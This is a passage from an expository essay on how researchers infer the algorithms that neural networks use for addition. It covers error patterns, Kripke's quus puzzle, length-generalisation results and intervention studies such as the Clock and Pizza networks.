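Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches algorithms between these groups, but they haven't worked out what the algorithms are. Their evidence also comes only from attention heads, because they expected feed-forward layers mainly to retrieve facts. But Nikankin and colleagues found feed-forward layers important for arithmetic in other language models, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. Attention heads bring together digits from different positions, and those positions shift when the lengths change. Gemma-2-2B could therefore use different heads to line up the digits and still add them in the same way.

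If a model switches procedures, its combined errors can match those of a procedure it never uses. Suppose a model follows the exact rule when both numbers have the same length and the adjacent-column rule when they don't. It would correctly answer 401 for 246 + 155, but answer 1301 instead of 1401 for 1246 + 155. On a test where half of the problems are of each kind, it would miss half of the carry chains, as the one-digit lookahead rule predicts.

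Sorting the errors by length would reveal the switch. Problems like 1256 + 142 = 1398, where the tens digits sum to 9 but the ones digits produce no carry, would also reveal it. The lookahead rule should get half of these wrong, while the switching model should get them all right.

Switching may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with length. But an experimenter who chooses the switching points after seeing the errors can fit any results by adding enough switches. The experimenter therefore has to specify where the model switches and then predict the errors on new problems.

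### Noise that fits too much

Adjustable noise can also let a wrong candidate match a network's error rate. A network that follows the one-digit lookahead rule perfectly gets the hundreds digit wrong on 5% of random three-digit sums. An experimenter who believes the network uses noisy rounding can set the noise to about 0.065 and predict the same error rate.

The fit is poor on particular problems. With noise of 0.065, noisy rounding predicts a wrong hundreds digit on 38% of problems like 161 + 241, where the carry potential is 1.02. The network makes no such errors, because the tens digits sum to 10, which guarantees a carry.

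But the experimenter could again make noisy rounding fit the errors by allowing a different noise level for each column sum. If the noise is very high when the column sums to 9 and zero otherwise, noisy rounding makes the same predictions as the lookahead rule. It is then no longer a rival explanation, because it only redescribes the lookahead rule's errors as noise.

Real noise levels may well vary, so fitting more than one isn't always a mistake. Wen and colleagues fitted a separate noise level for sums of three, four and five numbers. Each fit tests whether errors cluster near whole-number potentials, as noisy rounding predicts, but not whether the amount of noise is right, because the experimenters chose that amount to match the errors. A formula that predicted the noise for six numbers from the first three levels would be easier to prove wrong.

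### Finite tests and "quus"

However many sums a network gets right, it might go wrong on the next one. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a puzzle about meaning. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Everything they have done so far fits addition, but it also fits an invented operation called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

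A person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer, since 5 would fit the person's past use of "plus" equally well.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models. They argue that correct answers on any finite test, including one with unusually hard problems, can't show that a model has acquired the rule for addition. They consider several objections:

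- **Dispositions.** A trained model assigns probabilities to answers for new problems as well as old ones, so it seems to have a general disposition to add. They reply that the sceptic can ask why this is a disposition to add and not to "quadd".
- **Built-in biases.** The design of a network could favour the correct rule. In theory, transformers can carry out any computable procedure. They reply that this doesn't show that a transformer will learn the right procedure from examples.
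- **Learning in the limit.** A learner could keep a hypothesis until a counterexample appears, and settle on the truth eventually. They reply that this assumes the meaning of the words stays the same as the range of examples grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.
- **Shared practice.** Kripke's own answer is that a community corrects people who use "plus" wrongly. They reply that a model in a test faces a fixed set of past judgments and no continuing correction, and that a community's practice doesn't explain what ability produces the answers.

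Part of the puzzle is simple for someone testing a network. The experimenter has already chosen ordinary addition as the standard, so 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 whatever the network "means". The weights are also fixed, so anyone can enter the problem and see what the network outputs. The remaining practical risk is that the network departs from addition on untested problems.

Shintani's small network failed once the numbers passed 99. Barman and colleagues found that several models failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training. The table shows the share of sums the models got right.

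| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small with a special number decoder | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Marking each digit's position raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%. The marks don't help with carrying, so at least part of the model's failure must come from losing track of columns. Barman and colleagues take the collapse in accuracy as a sign that the models haven't acquired the rule, but they acknowledge that longer numbers test the reading of numbers as well as addition.

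In Marr's terms, the quus problem is about which function a network computes, while the choice between Clock and Pizza is about which algorithm it uses. Testing all 3,481 problems modulo 59 settles which function the network computes, but not which algorithm it uses. With six-digit numbers, there are hundreds of billions of problems, so both questions remain open.

Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, an explicit procedure for adding numbers one column at a time and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the written steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, it reached the right answer despite at least one error in the written steps. Some of these errors may be copying slips, and the written steps don't show how the network reached those answers.

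### From mechanism to errors

Researchers can also work out a network's mechanism first and use it to predict the network's errors. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* for recursive tasks, in which a procedure solves a problem by applying itself to smaller parts of it. They reconstructed the mechanisms that transformers had learned and used them to correctly predict up to 91% of the failures.

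Quirke and Barez made a smaller prediction of this kind, that their one-layer network would struggle with 445 + 555. Predictions like these are persuasive because they could easily have failed. Because they are specific, they also help researchers choose test problems when failures are too rare for random testing to find.

A candidate mechanism must predict the network's successes as well as its failures, because one that predicted failure on every problem would correctly predict 100% of the failures. Ideally, it should also predict the wrong answers themselves, as Charton's rules do. Even a candidate that does all this may make the same predictions as another mechanism.

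### What answers alone can establish

A network's answers can rule out a candidate algorithm more easily than they can prove one right. For example, if the exact rule allows slips on 2% of problems and a network gets half of its carry chains wrong, the exact rule is wrong for that network. If a candidate matches the errors, the network may use that procedure or any other that predicts the same answers, with the same probabilities, on the problems tested.

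That group of procedures can still be small enough to be informative. Gemma-2-9B's scores on problems whose tens digits sum to 9, for example, rule out every procedure that ignores the ones column. They don't show whether the model estimates a carry potential, switches between knowing and guessing, or does something else.

New problems can shrink the group further only if the procedures in it give different answers to them. To separate two procedures that give the same answer to every problem, the experimenter has to look at something other than the answers.

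### What interventions add

An intervention can distinguish two networks that make no errors by causing them to make different ones. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network's code for numbers. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between the two input numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With the first three circles restored, the Pizza network got 91.4% of problems right and the Clock network got them all right.

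Copying activity from one problem to another can also test a specific claim about what a component does, as Quirke and colleagues did with carry signals. The answers to ordinary problems could not have shown where in the network those signals were.

But interventions can also leave several accounts open. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions so that they could check every possible explanation of a given type. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A procedure can compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accepting either.

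Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against the network. They changed a step in each algorithm, made the matching change to the network's activity, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same result. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. When the researchers searched for parts of the network that could do the task alone, they found many, and a single part could have several valid interpretations.

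An "exclusive or" problem has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Addition has many more inputs. A claim that a component carries a 1 into the hundreds has to hold for thousands of pairs of problems, with different digits and carry chains of different lengths. Testing the claim on these pairs should rule out more rival explanations, but nobody has checked every alternative in a language model, and there are far too many to try.

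Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour or lets them control it. Those who want a single explanation would need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree. For an account of carrying, the evidence could include the network's wrong answers to new problems, the effect of copying a carry signal, and the particular errors caused by removing it.
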